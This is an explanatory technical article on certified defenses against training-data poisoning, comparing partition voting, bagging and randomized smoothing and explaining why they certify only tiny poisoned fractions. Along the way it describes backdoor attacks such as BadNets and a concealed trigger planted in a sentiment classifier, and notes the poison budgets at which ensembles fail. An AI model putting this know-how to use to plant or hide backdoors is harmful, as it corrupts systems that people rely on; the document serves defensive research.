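# Why certified defenses against training-data poisoning tolerate only tiny poisoned fractions

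## What does a certified defense against poisoned training data promise?

In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker changes, adds or removes a machine-learning model's training examples to control what the trained model does. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, an attack on a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Outside the laboratory, attackers have since sent millions of emails meant to mistrain Gmail's spam filter, and in 2016 Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay after users had corrupted it in less than a day.

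A certified defense is a way of training a model that comes with a proof that no attack up to a stated size would change a particular prediction. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. The stated size is usually around one percent of the training set, or far less. Researchers count poisoned examples in different ways, so the amount of protection depends partly on the counting method.

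### An image attack and a text attack

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu and colleagues poisoned a detector for US traffic signs. They took stop signs from the training images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on each, and labeled them as speed-limit signs. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned network. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

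This attack is a backdoor, meaning the model behaves normally until its input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. A developer who tests such a model on clean images sees nothing wrong. The attack was also dirty-label, meaning the attacker changed labels as well as pixels. An attacker who can submit files but can't control how others label them can use a clean-label attack, in which the labels stay correct. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones.

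Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, turned a film title into a trigger. They attacked a sentiment classifier, a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. To its 67,439 training examples they added 50 negative sentences about "James Bond: No Time to Die", labeled as positive. The trained model then labeled all 100 negative test sentences containing the title as positive. The researchers next replaced words in the poisoned sentences until no part of the title remained, so that searching for it would not reveal them. The resulting sentences were close to gibberish ("J flows brilliant is great"), but 50 of them still caused the model to label 49% of the negative test sentences as positive. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 94.8% to 94.7% at most.

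Other attacks need no trigger. The attacker picks one input in advance, say a particular loan application, and poisons the training set so that the model gets that one wrong.

### What the proof covers

Let *N* be the number of training examples and *m* the poison budget, the number of examples that the attacker may change. The poisoned fraction is *m*/*N*. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, treat training and prediction as a single procedure *A*, which takes a training set *D* and an input *x* and returns a label. A certificate for *x* at budget *m* is then a proof that

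*A*(*D*′, *x*) = *A*(*D*, *x*) for every training set *D*′ within *m* changes of *D*.

The largest *m* for which the proof holds is the certified radius of *x*. Nobody can find it by trying every *D*′. For a training set of only 1,000 examples and a budget of 10, Zhang and colleagues put the number of possible poisoned sets above 10³⁰. A defense therefore has to train in a way that makes the prediction easy to reason about. The most popular strategy, according to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026), is to train many base models on different parts of the data and let them vote. In Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), the standard defense of this type, the parts are *k* disjoint slices of about *s* = *N*/*k* examples each.

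A certified prediction can still be wrong, but it would then have been wrong without the attack too. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, gives loans and parole as cases where the guarantee is still useful, because the people affected want to know that nobody tampered with the training data to force an outcome.

The defender does not need a clean training set. If the suspect data are within *m* changes of the clean data, then the clean data are within *m* changes of the suspect data, so a radius of at least *m* computed on the suspect data guarantees the prediction that the clean data would have given. Zhang and colleagues treat certifying from the clean set and certifying from the suspect set as equivalent. But if an attacker only inserts examples, recovering the clean set means deleting them, so a proof on the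 suspect data has to cover deletions.

A certified radius is a lower bound on an input's robustness, which *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) defines as the smallest budget at which an attack on that input succeeds. If an image has a radius of 9, a tenth poisoned example might change its prediction, or the prediction might stay the same even with ten thousand. A small radius can come from a fragile model or a loose proof, and the radius alone doesn't show which.

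Developers test empirical defenses against known attacks but don't prove any guarantee about them. Most of these defenses search the training data for unusual-looking examples or the trained model for signs of a trigger. Some work well against the attacks they were built for. But NIST reports that filtering the training data works less well against stealthy attacks than against ones that poison a relatively large fraction of it. Two well-known filters also failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. When Wallace and colleagues searched for their own poisoned sentences, they found about half easily, but finding 90% required inspecting a large portion of the training set.

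Adaptive attackers, who design their attacks around a known defense, often break empirical defenses. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022) give this as the reason for studying certified defenses in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*. They also say that certified classifiers lose accuracy even when nobody attacks, and that their guarantees are weak.

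### How to read a curve of certified accuracy

Each test input has its own certified radius, so researchers summarize the radii with certified accuracy. At budget *m*, this is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least *m*. The formula in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) multiplies an indicator for a correct prediction by one for a certified prediction, then averages the products over the test inputs, so a wrong prediction adds nothing even if its radius is large.

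The curve never rises as *m* grows, because a certificate against ten changes also holds against nine. Its height at *m* = 0 is the accuracy without an attack (slightly less for defenses that sometimes abstain). The budget at which the curve drops to 50% is the median certified radius, the figure that papers quote most often.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) tests DPA on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, with three numbers of slices. With *k* = 50, and so *s* of about 1,000, the curve starts at 70.16% and falls to 50% at *m* = 9. With *k* = 250, it starts at 55.65% and falls to 50% at *m* = 5. With *k* = 1,000, it starts at 44.52%, already below half, so there is no median radius to report. Which version is better depends on the budget one cares about. Larger values of *k* do worse by the median, but they tend to push the tail of the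 curve further to the right, so a minority of images have certificates at budgets where the 50-slice version has none.

Some plots also include an undefended network. In Rosenfeld's plot for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the undefended network does worse than chance once an attacker has flipped 4% of the training labels, while the defended classifier keeps a certified accuracy of 75%. These results aren't directly comparable, because the undefended network's accuracy was measured under one attack and a better attack could lower it, while the certified accuracy is a guaranteed minimum against any attack within the budget.

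### One prediction or the average

Levine and Feizi compute certified accuracy as if the attacker could choose a different set of poisoned examples for each test input, but a real attacker must use one poisoned training set for all of them. Certified accuracy of 50% at *m* = 9 therefore means that at least half of the test images are still classified correctly under any single attack of that size, and the true share is probably higher.

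A bound on average error does not guarantee that the model will decide correctly on any particular input. Some earlier guarantees, such as the one by Steinhardt and co-authors (2017), bound only a model's average error on data from the same source as the clean training set. A guarantee of 99% average accuracy would allow 1,000 wrong decisions in every 100,000, and an attacker with a single target needs only one. Such a guarantee also leaves room for backdoors, because inputs with the trigger hardly ever appear in ordinary test data.

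### Why published figures are hard to compare

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, distinguish six kinds of attacker by whether they may insert, delete or modify examples, or some combination. In their framework, replacing one example with another counts as one change. Levine and Feizi instead add up insertions and deletions (the size of the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned sets), so replacing or relabeling an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. DPA's radius of 9 on CIFAR-10 thus covers nine inserted images but only four replaced ones. A defense with a radius of five replacements would be stronger against replacement, even though a table would list its radius as 5 and DPA's as 9.

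The figures change far more when the attacker can alter only labels. Levine and Feizi built a variant of DPA for this case. Because the images can be trusted, each base model can learn from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images without labels and uses only its own slice of the labels. The median radius rises from 9 insertions or deletions to 392 label flips. On the easy task of separating 1s from 7s, a specialized form of the method certified every correctly classified image against 5,952 flips among 13,007 training labels, or 46%. This guarantee does not cover an attacker who can add even one new image.

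The size of each change also matters. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) separates bounded attacks from unbounded ones, in which the adversary may inject arbitrary data points. A bound makes sense if altered images have to pass inspection, but the benefit can be small. Rose and Oprea limited the distance, in pixel space, between each original image and its poisoned version. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a limit of 1 gave substantially larger radii than no limit, but a limit of 2 gave almost no advantage.

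For a backdoor certificate, Zhang and colleagues require the prediction to stay the same when the attacker alters both the training set and the test input. By that standard DPA does not defend against backdoors, since its proof holds the test input fixed. But one can still compute DPA's radius for the photograph with the Post-it already on the sign, and if the radius is large enough, the poisoned ensemble must classify that photograph exactly as a clean ensemble would. In the *BadNets* experiments an unpoisoned network still recognized 81.3% of stop signs with the yellow square, so the clean ensemble's prediction would usually be correct. Published curves, however, are normally for clean test images, and the radii of images with triggers could be smaller.

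| Defense | Permitted changes to the training set | Cost of one relabeled example | Limit on the size of a change | Altered test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi, DPA | insert, delete | 2 | none | no |
| Levine and Feizi, label-only variant | relabel | 1 | labels only | no |
| Rosenfeld | relabel | 1 | labels only | no |
| Chen and colleagues | insert, delete, modify | 1 | none | no |
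| Zhang and colleagues | modify | 1 | a set number of features, the label, or both | optional |
| Rose and Oprea | modify | 1 | adjustable | optional |

Certificates also differ in how certain they are. DPA's certificates are exact, but defenses that estimate a vote by random sampling give certificates that hold only with high probability. Rose and Oprea, for example, accept an error rate of one in a thousand and train 10,000 models on MNIST to get their estimates.

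### Count and fraction

The certified fraction is the radius divided by the training set size *N*. DPA's radius of 9 insertions on CIFAR-10 is 9/50,000, or 0.018%, and the equivalent 4 replacements are 0.008%. On MNIST, which has 60,000 images, the median radius at *k* = 3,000 is 509, or 0.85%. On a set of 39,209 images of German traffic signs, the median radius is 20, or 0.05%. That set has 43 classes, though, so 20 images are about 2% of an average class, while 9 images are 0.2% of a CIFAR-10 class. If an attacker wants to corrupt one class, the fraction of that class may matter more than the fraction of the whole set.

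The poisoned fraction is the right measure when the amount of poison an attacker can add grows with the training set. If someone controls a fixed share of the websites from which a developer collects text, doubling the collection doubles the poison. If an attacker can add only a fixed number of examples, such as 50 fake reviews, the count is the right measure. Those 50 reviews make up 0.07% of a training set of 67,439 sentences but less than 0.0001% of one with 67 million. Experiments would have to test whether 50 would still be enough in the larger set.

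Both measures also depend on which data *N* counts. Liu and colleagues trained voting ensembles on STL10, a set of 5,000 labeled images. When the base models learned from scratch, the average radius was 2.8. This average includes only correctly classified test images, so it is not comparable with a median over all test images. When the base models started from an encoder, a network that OpenAI had already trained to turn images into useful features, the average rose to 68.8, or 1.4% of the 5,000. The encoder had learned from 400 million image-caption pairs, which the researchers assumed to be clean, and the certificate does not cover an attacker who poisons even one of those pairs.

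## Why does voting among models trained on separate slices of data cap the tolerable fraction?

DPA uses each training example to train only one of its models, so a poisoned example can change at most one vote. Changing just over half the votes is always enough to change the result, and the proof has to allow for a single poisoned example changing its slice's vote. If each slice holds 1,000 examples, the certificate therefore can't cover more than one poisoned example in 2,000.

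Researchers have since changed how the slices overlap and how the votes are counted. These changes raise the certificates somewhat but leave the limit roughly where it was. The limit rises only when the base models can learn from smaller slices, or when someone can prove that one bad example won't change a base model's vote.

### From votes to a certificate

DPA assigns each training example to a slice using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the example into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by *k*, and use the remainder as the slice number. The slice number has to depend on that example alone. If a developer filled the slices in order of arrival, one image inserted at the front could push every later image into a different slice and alter all *k* models.

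The developer then trains one base model on each slice. Training has to be repeatable, so that a slice with the same contents always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the examples within each slice and fixing the random seed. At prediction time, the class with the most votes wins, and ties go to the class with the lower index.

Inserting or deleting one example changes one slice, and so at most one vote. The attacker gains most if that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, because the lead then shrinks by two. Write *n*(*c*) for the votes of the winning class *c* and *n*(*c*′) for those of a rival *c*′. Let *t*(*c*′) be 1 if the rival would win a tie against *c*, and 0 otherwise. The certified radius is

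⌊( *n*(*c*) − max [ *n*(*c*′) + *t*(*c*′) ] ) / 2⌋,

where the maximum runs over all rivals and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 50 base models vote on a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog. Dog gets 28 votes, cat 12, deer 4, frog 3 and horse 3. Cat comes before dog in the list of classes, so cat would win a tie, and the radius is ⌊(28 − 12 − 1)/2⌋ = 7. After seven changed votes, dog still leads by 21 to 19. An eighth makes it 20 to 20, and the prediction becomes cat. If cat had received the 28 votes and dog the 12, cat would still have won the tie, and the radius would have been 8.

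The proof assumes that the attacker knows the hash function and can put each poisoned example in whichever slice does the most damage. It also assumes that a single changed example gives the attacker full control of a base model's vote. This second assumption is usually far too pessimistic, but it means the proof works for any base model, including deep networks that nobody knows how to analyze.

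### The ceiling of 1/(2*s*)

The largest possible lead is *k* votes to none, which gives a radius of *k*/2 at most. The training set has *N* = *ks* examples, so the certified fraction can't exceed

(*k*/2) / (*ks*) = 1/(2*s*).

The largest tolerable fraction doesn't depend on the size of the training set. With ten times as much data, a developer can train ten times as many models on slices of the same size and tolerate ten times as many poisoned examples, so the fraction stays the same. Replacing an example counts as two changes and can affect two slices, so the largest tolerable fraction is half as large for replacements. In a graph, one poisoned object can affect even more slices if the hash function is badly chosen, and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) accounts for the number of affected slices in its version of DPA.

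Most votes aren't unanimous. If *g* is the winner's lead as a share of all votes, the certified fraction is about *g*/(2*s*), ignoring ties and rounding. To certify a larger fraction, a developer has to shrink *s* without shrinking *g* by as large a proportion.

The ceiling on the tolerable poisoned fraction is 0.05% with slices of 1,000 examples, 0.5% with slices of 100, and 1% with slices of 50. The table shows how slice size affected the base models in Levine and Feizi's experiments. These results are several years old, and the base models used a network design from 2013.

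| Training set | Slices (*k*) | Slice size (*s*) | Ceiling | Median radius | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 600 (1.0%) | 448 (0.75%) | 77.0% | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 1,500 (2.5%) | 509 (0.85%) | 49.5% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 25 (0.05%) | 9 (0.018%) | 56.4% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 125 (0.25%) | 5 (0.010%) | 35.2% | 55.7% |
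| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 (1.0%) | none | 23.2% | 44.5% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 25 (0.064%) | 20 (0.051%) | 73.9% | 89.2% |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 50 (0.13%) | 4 (0.010%) | 35.6% | 55.9% |

With 50 examples per slice, the ceiling on the tolerable poisoned fraction is 1% for both digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. A network trained on 50 examples can read most digits, but on CIFAR-10 it reaches only 23% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. With slices of 100, a CIFAR-10 base model would presumably reach between 23% and 35%.

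The table also shows why smaller slices can reduce the radius. On CIFAR-10, going from 1,000 to 200 images per slice multiplies the ceiling by five. But the median radii imply that the lead at the median falls from about 18 of 50 votes (36%) to about 10 of 250 (4%). This ninefold drop in the lead's share of the votes outweighs the higher ceiling, so the radius shrinks. On MNIST, going from 50 to 20 digits per slice raises the ceiling by a factor of 2.5 and cuts the lead's share by a factor of 2.2, so the radius grows slightly.

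Ordinary ensemble methods don't face this problem because they can use large, overlapping samples. Levine and Feizi cite a 2003 recommendation to train each model on half of the training set for the best accuracy. Each poisoned example would then appear in the training samples of about half of the models.

The conflict gets worse on harder tasks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tested DPA on a version of ImageNet with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A single model trained on all the images reached 52.5% accuracy. Splitting them into three slices, which can guarantee a prediction against at most one poisoned image, reduced accuracy to 35.9%. Sixteen slices reduced it to 18.3% and can guarantee a prediction against at most 8 poisoned images, or 0.0006% of the training set.

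Wang and Feizi also made the base models narrower as the number of slices grew, which could explain some of the loss, but probably not much. A single network of the width they used for four slices reached 50.7% when trained on all the data, whereas the four-slice ensemble reached 32.1%.

Voting could in theory produce an accurate ensemble from inaccurate base models, as long as their mistakes differ. MNIST comes close to this, with base models at 49.5% accuracy and the vote at 93.4%. Voting helped less on ImageNet, where it raised accuracy from 24.0% to 32.1% with four slices. Wang and Feizi therefore suggest a rule of thumb in which the number of slices equals the size of the training set divided by *n*, the number of examples a single model needs to reach the desired accuracy. Since the slices can't be much smaller than *n*, the ceiling on the tolerable poisoned fraction is about 1/(2*n*).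 Easier goals need fewer examples. When a prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the top 100 of the 1,000, accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 83.2% with 16 slices.

### Why trusted images help so much

Levine and Feizi's label-only variant assumes that the attacker can change labels but not images. It first trains one network on all the images, without labels, to learn features that help tell them apart. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, each base model is then a simple linear classifier on top of those features, trained with the labels from its own slice. Because the network has already learned what edges, wheels and fur look like, the 50 labels in a slice are needed only to name groups of images that the features already separate.

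With 50 labels per slice on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a base model rises from 23.2% to 75.8%, and the accuracy of the vote rises from 44.5% to 89.0%. The median radius is 392 label flips, or 0.78% of the training set. It is 176 flips (0.45%) with 400 slices on the traffic signs and 645 flips (1.1%) with 3,000 slices on MNIST.

The researchers also changed how they assign examples to slices. They sort the images and assign each one by its position in the list. Flipping a label doesn't change that position, so each flip affects only one slice.

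These results show the ceiling more clearly than DPA's own results do. On CIFAR-10, the median radius was 25 flips with 50 slices, which is the maximum, and 124 out of a possible 125 with 250 slices. The base models agreed so well that only the number of slices limited the certificate.

In the extreme case, each slice contains one label, and the ceiling on the tolerable fraction is 50%. Levine and Feizi could go that far on the unusually easy task of separating handwritten 1s from 7s, because the unlabeled images fall into two clusters on their own. Each of the 13,007 labels then counts as one vote on which cluster is which digit. They certified correct predictions even if 46% of the labels were flipped.

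### Overlapping slices and run-off votes

DPA is still the reference point for this kind of work. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) cites it as the example of a certified defense that succeeds for classifiers. Several groups have tried to get stronger guarantees from the same votes.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) lets the slices overlap. Its method, Finite Aggregation, splits the training set into *kd* small parts and trains *kd* base models on *d* parts each. With *k* = 50 and *d* = 32, that makes 1,600 parts and 1,600 models. Each model still sees about a fiftieth of the data, so it is about as accurate as before. Each poisoned example now reaches 32 models, which is still a fiftieth of the votes.

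The improvement comes from accounting for how those 32 models vote. Under DPA, the attacker can aim at slices whose only model supports the winner, so every poisoned example moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up. Under Finite Aggregation, some of the 32 models an example reaches may already support the runner-up, and the attacker gains nothing from them. The proof adds up the damage from the *m* most vulnerable parts instead of assuming the maximum damage for each one.

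With these settings, Finite Aggregation's proof gave 38% of CIFAR-10 test images a larger radius than DPA's proof would have given for the same 1,600 models. The average increase for those images was 1.18 examples. Compared with DPA itself, the largest gains in certified accuracy were 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the traffic signs. But if the vote is unanimous, every group supports the winner, so every poisoned example does full damage and the radius is *k*/2 again.

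*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes the vote instead. A neural network gives every class a score, but DPA uses only the top class and discards the other scores. A run-off keeps the two classes with the most votes, and each base model then votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. In the dog example, ten models voted for deer, frog or horse. If eight of them score dog above cat, dog wins the second round by 36 to 14. The radius rises from 7 to 10, unless the attacker can defeat dog another way with fewer changes to the training data.

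The attacker has two other strategies. One is to keep dog out of the second round by getting two other classes past it in the first. The other is to replace cat in the second round with a third class that does better against dog. Rezaei and colleagues compute a lower bound on the number of changes to the training data that each strategy needs, and certify the prediction against any attack that makes fewer changes than the smallest bound.

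Their method needs no extra training, but it slightly lowers accuracy when nobody attacks, because models that had been wrong about an image now help decide its label. They combined it with Finite Aggregation and with an anonymous reviewer's suggestion to train several models on each slice with different random seeds and average their scores. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50 when the attacker may insert or delete up to 10 or 20 images.

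| Defense | Models trained | 10 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 50.3% | 19.9% |
| DPA with run-off | 50 | 49.1% | 21.3% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 52.6% | 22.0% |
| 16 models per slice, with run-off | 800 | 52.7% | 27.5% |
| 32 models per slice, with run-off | 1,600 | 61.5% | 47.6% |

The last row is hard to interpret. Increasing the models per slice from 16 to 32 added 20 points at a budget of 20, but the same increase on the traffic signs added less than half a point. Going from 8 to 16 on CIFAR-10 with 250 slices made almost no difference. The 47.6% could be an outlier.

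At a budget of 26 poisoned images, certified accuracy is zero in every row, because the images can reach 26 of the 50 slices, a majority. A run-off can recover wasted votes, but there are none if the first round is unanimous. Training more models per slice makes each slice's vote more accurate, but each slice still has only one vote.

### Random samples

Bagging is an older ensemble method that trains each base model on a random sample of the training set. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a certificate for it. Let each sample contain *s* examples, drawn with replacement. If the attacker modifies *m* of the *N* training examples, a sample misses all of them with probability (1 − *m*/*N*)^*s*. Only models trained on the other samples can change their votes, so the prediction is safe as long as the winner's lead is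 more than twice the share of those models. For a unanimous vote this requires

*m*/*N* < 1 − 2^(−1/*s*) ≈ 0.69/*s*.

The ceiling is therefore about 1.4% for samples of 50, 0.69% for samples of 100 and 0.07% for samples of 1,000. It is a bit higher than DPA's because two poisoned examples are sometimes in the same sample, which gives the attacker only one vote for both. This difference is small when there is little poison. Levine and Feizi calculate that 200 flipped labels in a set of 60,000 would affect 15.4% of random samples of 50, compared with at most 16.7% of separate slices.

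The certificate applies to an ideal vote among models trained on all possible samples, which are too many to train. Jia and colleagues estimate this vote from 1,000 models and accept a 0.1% chance that any certificate in their test set is wrong. Relying on an estimate reduces the protection they can certify. With 10,000 test images, their formula guarantees the winning label only about 98% of the ideal vote on an image, even if all 1,000 models agree. The 0.1% limit also covers only a fixed number of test inputs, so the risk of a false certificate grows if a deployed system keeps answering new ones.

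Wang and colleagues report that DPA usually does better than bagging against insertions. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 10, DPA certified more than 46% of test images and bagging certified less than 40%. Bagging can do better against replacements, which count twice under DPA. On MNIST, bagging with samples of 100 had a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 changes of any kind. DPA with 1,200 slices needs a budget of 200 to cover 100 replacements, and its certified accuracy at that budget is 86.5%.

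Jia and colleagues also prove that their radius is the best possible without assumptions about the base models. If an attacker could poison more examples than the radius allows, some learning algorithm would produce the same votes on the clean data and still let the attack succeed. A better proof alone therefore can't enlarge the radius, although some later defenses change the method by adding noise to the samples.

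### Certifying many predictions together

*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many predictions a single poisoned training set could change at once, instead of letting the attacker choose a new one for each test image. The calculation is an optimization problem with a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker has reached each slice. Solving it exactly takes too long for large test sets, so the researchers divide the test images into batches and add up the worst case for each batch, which still gives a valid guarantee.

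On CIFAR-10 with 50 slices and a budget equal to a quarter of the slices, this raised certified accuracy from 38.8% to 43.4%. Wang and colleagues found a smaller increase, from 67.9% to 68.8%, when the attacker could change only one example.

These gains also end once the attacker has reached more than half of the base models. A worst-case attacker can then change every prediction in the test set together, so the collective guarantee is zero. Chen and colleagues prove this for any form of bagging. The number of examples the attacker needs depends on how many models train on each one. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with 50 random samples of 1,000 images, the guarantee vanished at a budget of 10% of the number of models, because some images were in many samples. Using a hash function to assign the images prevented this with almost no loss of accuracy.

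### The cost of training many models

Each DPA base model trains on little data, so training even a large ensemble takes less time than one might expect. On a single graphics processor, Levine and Feizi needed about 1.5 minutes per model for 50 slices of CIFAR-10, or 75 minutes in total. With 1,000 slices, each model took 0.3 minutes and the whole ensemble took five hours. The 3,000 models for MNIST took about 13.5 hours. Developers can train the models in parallel.

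Finite Aggregation takes *d* times as much computation. For CIFAR-10 with 250 slices and *d* = 16, Rezaei and colleagues report that it took 47.3 hours. DPA with a run-off took about 3 hours, but had higher certified accuracy at budgets of 20 and above.

Wang and Feizi reduced computing time by dividing each network's width by the square root of the number of slices. Training 16 of these narrower models on ImageNet took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-width model. Classifying the 50,000 validation images took 78 seconds with the 16 models and 14 seconds with the full-width model. Computing time is therefore a smaller obstacle than the lack of data in each slice.

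### What happens beyond the ceiling

An attack that uses more poison than the ceiling allows can still fail. Wang and Feizi pasted a black square on some ImageNet training images and changed their labels to a target class. With 32 poisoned images, the trigger worked on 70.3% of test images for a single model and 22.5% for a 16-slice ensemble, whose certificates can cover at most 8 poisoned images. With a one-pixel trigger and 1,281 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 67.4% of the time against the single model and 0.35% against the ensemble. But with the larger square and 384 poisoned images, it succeeded 97.3% of the time against the ensemble.

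In these experiments, changing one base model's vote usually took several poisoned images. If someone could prove that changing any vote takes at least *r* poisoned examples instead of one, a certificate's ceiling would rise from 1/(2*s*) to *r*/(2*s*).

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) does this for label flips. Its method, EnsembleCert, uses the internals of the base models to calculate how many flips each one can withstand, then combines the results into a certificate for the vote. When the base models were robust, a few large slices gave stronger guarantees than many small ones. So the 1/(2*s*) ceiling comes partly from treating base models as black boxes. For now the exact calculation works only for sufficiently wide neural networks, and it doesn't cover inserted or altered images.

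A larger radius still wouldn't protect against every trigger. A vote certificate guarantees only that the ensemble gives the same answer it would have given without poisoning, and a sticker that covers most of a stop sign might fool an unpoisoned ensemble too. So Wang and Feizi say that voting defenses protect against backdoors only if the trigger would fail without poisoned training data. Removing this condition requires a second proof about changes to the test input, which a later defense called PECAN provides for each base model.

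## Why does adding random noise to the training data certify so little?

Voting defenses treat a base model as compromised if its training data includes even one poisoned example, even if the attacker changed only a single pixel. Randomized smoothing accounts for the size of the change. The developer adds random noise to the training data, trains many models on different noisy copies, and uses their most common answer. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes, it hides them, and the developer can prove that the answer stays the same.

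But many small changes add up to a large one, and hiding a large change takes so much noise that the models can no longer learn from the images. The strongest results come from combining noise with small random samples. They cover poisoning of 2% to 3.5% of the training set, but only on an easy two-class task and only if each poisoned image stays very close to the original.

### Noise around one test image

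Researchers first used smoothing against attackers who alter an input after training. To label an image, the defender makes thousands of copies, adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and runs the classifier on each copy. The defender then uses the most common label as the prediction.

Let *p*_A be the share of copies that get the winning label and *p*_B the share that get the runner-up. The prediction provably stays the same if the attacker moves the image by less than

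(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve (99% becomes 2.33, and 1% becomes −2.33). The distance is the ordinary Euclidean one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white moves an image by 1, and turning four white moves it by 2.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image. When an attacker moves the image, the new cloud still overlaps the old one, so if the classifier gives almost all of the old cloud one label, it must give much of the new cloud the same label. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary directly in the attacker's path. If 99% of the cloud lies on the near side of that boundary, the boundary is 2.33σ from the center, and the attacker has to move the image at least that far to change the prediction. With σ = 0.5, this distance is 1.16, so the guarantee covers turning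 one pixel from black to white but not two.

The proof uses only the two shares, so it works for any classifier. No proof from those shares alone could certify more, because the classifier with the flat boundary is consistent with them.

### The training set as one long list of numbers

In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) applied this argument to training. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so the whole training set is one point in a space with about 47 million dimensions. The label that a model trained on this set gives a fixed test image is a function of that point. To smooth this function, the defender adds noise to every training image, trains a model, and repeats this with fresh noise. Weber and colleagues trained 1,000 models this way for MNIST and another 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

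The certificate uses the same formula, but the distance is now measured across the whole training set. If the attacker moves each of *m* images by a distance *e*, the squared changes add up to *me*², so the training set moves by *e*√*m*. A certified radius of *R* therefore covers fewer than (*R*/*e*)² poisoned images.

The number of models limits *R*. Even if all 1,000 models agree, the defender can conclude only that *p*_A is at least 99.3%, with a one-in-a-thousand error rate. That share corresponds to 2.46 standard deviations, so with the σ of 0.5 that Weber and colleagues used on MNIST, *R* is at most 1.23. An *R* of 1.23 covers 151 images if each moves by 0.1, but only one image if each moves by 1. A million models would raise the 2.46 to about 4.35, which would only triple the number of images.

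The other way to increase *R* is to add more noise. Suppose a defender wants to certify against 600 poisoned MNIST images, or 1% of the set, each moved by a distance of 1. The total shift is √600, or 24.5, so with 1,000 models σ has to be about 10, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

A larger training set could make up for some of this. A classifier that averaged all the images of each class would cancel out much of the noise, so the amount it could tolerate would grow with √*N*. Its certified count would grow in proportion to *N*, and the certified fraction would stay the same. But such a classifier can separate only classes whose average images differ clearly, which is more realistic for digits than for photographs.

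*RAB* tested faint triggers, with a distance of 0.1. A one-pixel trigger of that size changes a gray pixel by a tenth of the range from black to white, much fainter than the yellow squares in the *BadNets* attack. The experiments fine-tuned pretrained networks on 0.1% of the training images, which is 60 images for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. On test images for which the backdoor had fooled an undefended model, certified accuracy was 23% to 24% on MNIST, 24% to 25% on CIFAR-10, and 9% to 16% on ImageNette, a set of higher-resolution photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on ordinary images barely fell on MNIST and dropped by about three percentage points on CIFAR-10.

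Models trained only on noisy images do badly on clean ones, so the researchers also added noise to the test image. Each model gets its own fixed noise pattern, determined by a hash of the model file. On ImageNette, adding noise to the test image raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

RAB's guarantee doesn't cover changes to labels. It compares the poisoned model with one trained on the same images without the trigger but with any wrong labels still in place. Weber and colleagues point out that an attacker who only flips labels could still succeed.

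With uniform noise, where every value within a fixed range is equally likely, the certificate can't cover any change larger than the range, because the possible noisy versions of the original and changed data no longer overlap. For smaller changes, it also covers fewer poisoned images than Gaussian noise does. If all 1,000 models agree and the attacker changes one pixel in each poisoned image by a tenth of the range, the formula for uniform noise in *RAB* covers 6 images, compared with 50 for Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation.

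### How the number of features matters

At σ = 0.5, a typical draw of noise moves the MNIST training set by about 3,400 (σ times the square root of 47 million), but the certificate covers a shift of at most 1.23. The noise is spread over 47 million directions, with a standard deviation of only σ in each, while the attacker can put the whole change into one. Most of the noise therefore makes learning harder without hiding the attack.

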